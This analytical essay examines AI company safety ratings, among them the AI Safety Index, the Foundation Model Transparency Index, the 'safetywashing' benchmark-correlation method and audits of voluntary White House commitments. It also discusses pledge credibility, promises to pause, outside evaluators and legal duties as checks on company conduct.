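Seven experts read the evidence, and each graded the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total. It set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. If experts weighed those indicators equally, each one on safety frameworks would count for 4.2% of the total and each one on information sharing for 1.7%. The lack of fixed weights makes it hard for a company to work out which document would raise its score most, but it also makes it hard for readers to tell why a score changed.

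The overall scores use the American scale, on which a C is worth 2.0 and an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

The small changes in the top companies' scores may not reflect changes in their safety practices. The 2026 edition had a new panel member and two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, and either could move a score by a few hundredths. Letter grades near the cutoffs are also uncertain, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the report's tables and a C+ in its text.

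The companies supply some of the evidence themselves. The institute sent each company 35 questions in April 2026, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Answering is one of the indicators for information sharing, so a company can earn some credit just by taking part. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the previous edition, Cumming (2025) called the companies' participation a win for transparency. The institute cannot check most of what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

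xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 shows why this matters. Its grade for current harms was an F in both editions. Its grade for information sharing dropped from C to D and its grade for governance from D to F, and it did not answer the 2026 survey, although it had answered the previous one. The company may have become less careful, but it may also have only become less willing to give graders information.

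### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades only openness. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use and effects.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Who compiled the evidence | Average | Highest |
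|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Scores rose in 2024 largely because companies disclosed more. They had to submit reports that year and published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of this information described existing practices. For example, several companies gained points by stating that they had not used human labour to create training data.

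The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 is harder to interpret, because Wan and colleagues made the indicators more demanding and also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine companies average about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop.

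Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Under the same revised indicators, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37, while Amazon lost only 2.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. They may have supplied facts the researchers would not have found, or companies with more to show may have been more willing to write a report. Anthropic did not submit one, so its score depends on what the researchers could collect. One of the lead researchers also took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed this and had finalised the scores before he started.

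Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. This resembles the case in the status models where people care mainly about staying out of the bottom class. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company values it, which suggests that outside pressure has been fairly weak.

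This index scores companies on what they disclose, so a higher score does not mean that a company treats people better. One indicator covers whether a company discloses how it pays the people who produce its data, where they live and what protections they have. A company that paid its raters badly could earn the point by publishing the details, while one that paid well but published nothing would not. The information is still useful to unions and journalists, but improving raters' pay would require outside pressure.

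### Safety scores that rise with capability

A grader could avoid some of these problems by testing the models directly. Four of the nine indicators for current harms in the AI Safety Index use benchmark scores. But a model may score better on a safety benchmark because it is more capable, even if its developer has done no additional work on safety.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. It proposes a three-step test for this.

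1. Collect the scores of many models on tests of general capability. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.
2. Combine the scores into one capability score for each model. They used the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. It captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models.
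3. Rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

For the last step they used Spearman's correlation. If n is the number of models, no two are tied, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank sum to 4, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80%. A safety benchmark that correlated this strongly with capability would add little information to the capability ranking.

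Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. In the table, higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
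| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
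| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |

A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and appear to have made progress on honesty. The sycophancy result is more informative because more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. To improve on this benchmark, a company would have had to counteract this tendency.

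The choice of formula can matter as much as the topic. The Brier score and RMS calibration error are both used to judge whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. But the Brier score also reflects how often the model is right, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error.

Ren and colleagues also describe how a benchmark can lose its intended meaning. BBQ includes a set of unambiguous questions for comparison with its ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous set have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

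A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with models' general capabilities. More capable models may cause fewer accidents because they understand instructions better, and users benefit from that. But the correlation suggests that the developer would probably have got the improvement anyway, so the company deserves less credit for it. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that gave models random scores would also have a correlation close to zero.

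The correlations can also change. The models included Llama 3 and Mixtral, and newer models may behave differently, especially if developers have trained them to be less sycophantic. Anyone using the method would have to recalculate the correlations with current models.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later used "safety-washing" more broadly, and one applied it to companies that market their products as safer than others when they differ little on the largest risks. Running the original test on the four benchmarks in the AI Safety Index would show whether the leading companies earn part of their grade just by having stronger models.

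### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and rewarding outsiders who find flaws.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company, two researchers looked for proof in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

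OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13.3%. The average was 53.3%.

These scores don't mean that companies broke nearly half of their promises, because only one of the eight commitments required them to report to the public. A company could have kept the others without publishing any proof. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, particularly how they guard their model weights, and they scored especially badly on that commitment. The paper gives the average score for it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, entirely because Palantir has a zero in one list and full marks in a table.

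Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make no such models passed automatically. Every company got the point for joining a safety forum because they all belonged to a government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

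The audit also can't show what the commitments changed. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues think the first group's existing practices probably fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. None met the indicator for helping citizens understand AI.

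Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what would count as keeping them, suit each company's role and let the public check whether they were kept. For example, companies could publish a report after six months on what they had done about each promise. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions, though they don't treat the page as proof that the company kept its commitments.

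### When a pledge is worth believing

According to signalling theory in economics, employers can learn something about a candidate's ability from a difficult degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, because less able people would find it harder to finish. The public can similarly learn something about a company from a pledge if a careless company would find it too expensive to make.

Suppose a safety pledge brings any company goodwill worth 10. Keeping it costs a careful company 4 and a careless one 16, because the careless company would have to change more. A company that breaks the pledge saves this cost but loses 30 if it is caught.

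| Chance of being caught | Value of pledging and breaking it | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | Breaks the pledge, since keeping it is worth only 6 | Pledges and breaks it |
| 20% | 4 | Keeps the pledge | Pledges and breaks it |
| 50% | −5 | Keeps the pledge | Makes no pledge |

The last row is the only one in which the public can tell from the pledge whether a company is careful or careless. In general, let R be the goodwill gained from the pledge, p the chance of being caught breaking it, and L the loss that follows. The pledge separates the two kinds of company if keeping it costs the careful company less than R and the careless company more than R, and if p·L is greater than R. In this example, p must exceed one third.

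A pledge is more credible if it is hard to fake and easy to check, and if breaking it would hurt the company. The 2023 commitments were hard to check, and a company faced no set penalty for breaking them. The public could have learned more from a promise to publish the results of outside tests by a certain date, because anyone could see whether the company had kept it.

A commitment can be costly but still hard to check. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company that only wanted to look principled would probably have kept the contract. But when an interviewer later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a possible link between the model and a strike on a school in Iran, he said he did not know how the military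 had used the model. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

### Promises to pause

The most demanding promise an AI company can make is probably to stop developing its models if it can't make them safe. Anthropic made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs at each level of risk, but dropped it in version 3.0, issued in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company now commits only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

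The institute found similar changes at other companies. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has in effect abandoned its earlier commitments to pause, and Meta has weakened its position.

The case for such conditions is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. Suppose a careful company leads a careless rival by two months. If it pauses for six months, the rival will reach the same capability four months before the careful company resumes work, and will decide alone how to use it. With a lead of a year, the careful company could pause for six months and still be ahead. A company that expects to have only a short lead may think it more honest to drop its promise to pause than to leave in place a promise it would break.

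The institute's reviewers accused the companies of changing the standards they had set for themselves, and one thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. The reviewers want a pause to be a firm commitment that does not depend on competitors. They also worry that if each company relaxes its rules because others might, all will end up with weaker rules.

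The change also makes the promise harder to check. Under the earlier policy, outsiders could have said that Anthropic had broken its word if they learned that it was continuing to develop a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. They would have almost no way to show that it had broken a promise to consider a pause, since the company can always say that it considered one.

Dropping the promise did not visibly hurt Anthropic's grade. Its overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. The two new indicators do not explain the rise, because that domain had the same number of indicators in both editions. Reviewers praised the new policy for its detailed definitions and for providing for outside reviews. The grade might have risen further if Anthropic had kept the promise, but a company that looked only at its own result would conclude that a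 more detailed document can make up for a weaker commitment.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of leading models, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute objects that all these offers depend on companies in several countries stopping together under terms everyone can verify. None of the companies offered to stop first or defined what would start or end a pause.

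These conditional offers are more believable than a company's promise to stop on its own, because each company would give up less by keeping them. But they may never take effect. If five companies each had an independent 80% chance of accepting the terms, all five would accept only about a third of the time. The offers could still help if a government or another organisation worked out the terms and checked that every company had stopped.

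### Outside evaluators and a new accord

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. This could make other promises easier to check, because people inside a company can see things that it does not publish. How much it helps will depend on whether the evaluators can publish unfavorable findings and who can dismiss them.

The Future of Life Institute found almost no genuinely independent reviews of companies' safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish freely. OpenAI also told the institute that some outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. An embedded evaluator who arrived that late could do nothing about risks from the company's own use of the model.

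On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House. A voluntary agreement lets companies try different methods, and they can sign one much faster than a legislature can pass a law. But if the accord lacks precise terms and regular public reports, researchers who audit it will, like Wang and colleagues, be able to count what companies have published without knowing which promises they have kept.

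### Reputation and legal duties

Reputational pressure works best on companies that want to be known for safety. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index didn't answer its survey, and those four had the lowest scores. A company that competes mainly on price may lose few customers over a failing grade.

A law can also give these companies a reason to be careful, even if they don't care about their reputation. The Future of Life Institute cites Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, and the EU's AI Act. It lists fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover under China's binding rules, and regulators there can also suspend a service. In the signalling example, an audit makes the company more likely to be caught, and a fine increases its loss if it is.

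Legal duties can be gamed as well. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy, the company can pass by weakening the policy. Vague thresholds also make it easier to pass, because the auditor can't show that the company crossed them. The institute's panel warns that the new laws will achieve little if regulators treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

The index may also underrate companies that take precautions because a regulator requires them, since graders who look for a published safety framework could miss those precautions. Chinese companies publish few voluntary commitments, which the institute thinks may partly reflect what their government expects of them. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to reduce this problem. Good laws at home don't guarantee a good grade, though. Mistral, for example, came last even though it is based in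 the European Union, which the institute considers a leader in regulating AI safety.

Companies could also report privately to governments and to each other. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which governments would receive commercially sensitive details, while other developers and independent experts would see only information about risks and safeguards. Developers would receive this information only if they shared some of their own. This would give them a reason to take part that doesn't depend on public praise, and they could report weaknesses that would be dangerous to publish. Somebody would still have to check the reports, since a company could submit trivial ones to get access to other companies' information.

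### Finding out whether grades change conduct

None of these studies isolates the effect of a grade on what a company does, because the indexes grade the leading companies at about the same time, and new laws, lawsuits and competition also affect those companies. The closest thing to direct evidence is the information that companies published in 2024 because researchers asked for it for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The companies changed what they disclosed, but not necessarily how they worked.

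Evidence from outside AI suggests that the pressure from grades may be indirect. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen of an index that grades technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen read internal documents, interviewed people from companies and campaign groups, and concluded that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information. This helps explain how a grade might matter, but interviews can't show what companies would have done without the grade.

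A grader could run a better test by listing 40 safety practices, choosing 20 at random for the public index, and privately tracking the other 20 using the same kinds of evidence. If companies improved more on the published practices, the index would probably be the reason. If they neglected the unpublished ones, the index may have drawn effort away from them, or a good grade may have helped staff excuse shortcuts elsewhere (moral licensing). The test would need evidence that companies do not write themselves, such as inspections or confidential interviews with staff. Otherwise it might again measure only which documents companies had decided to publish.
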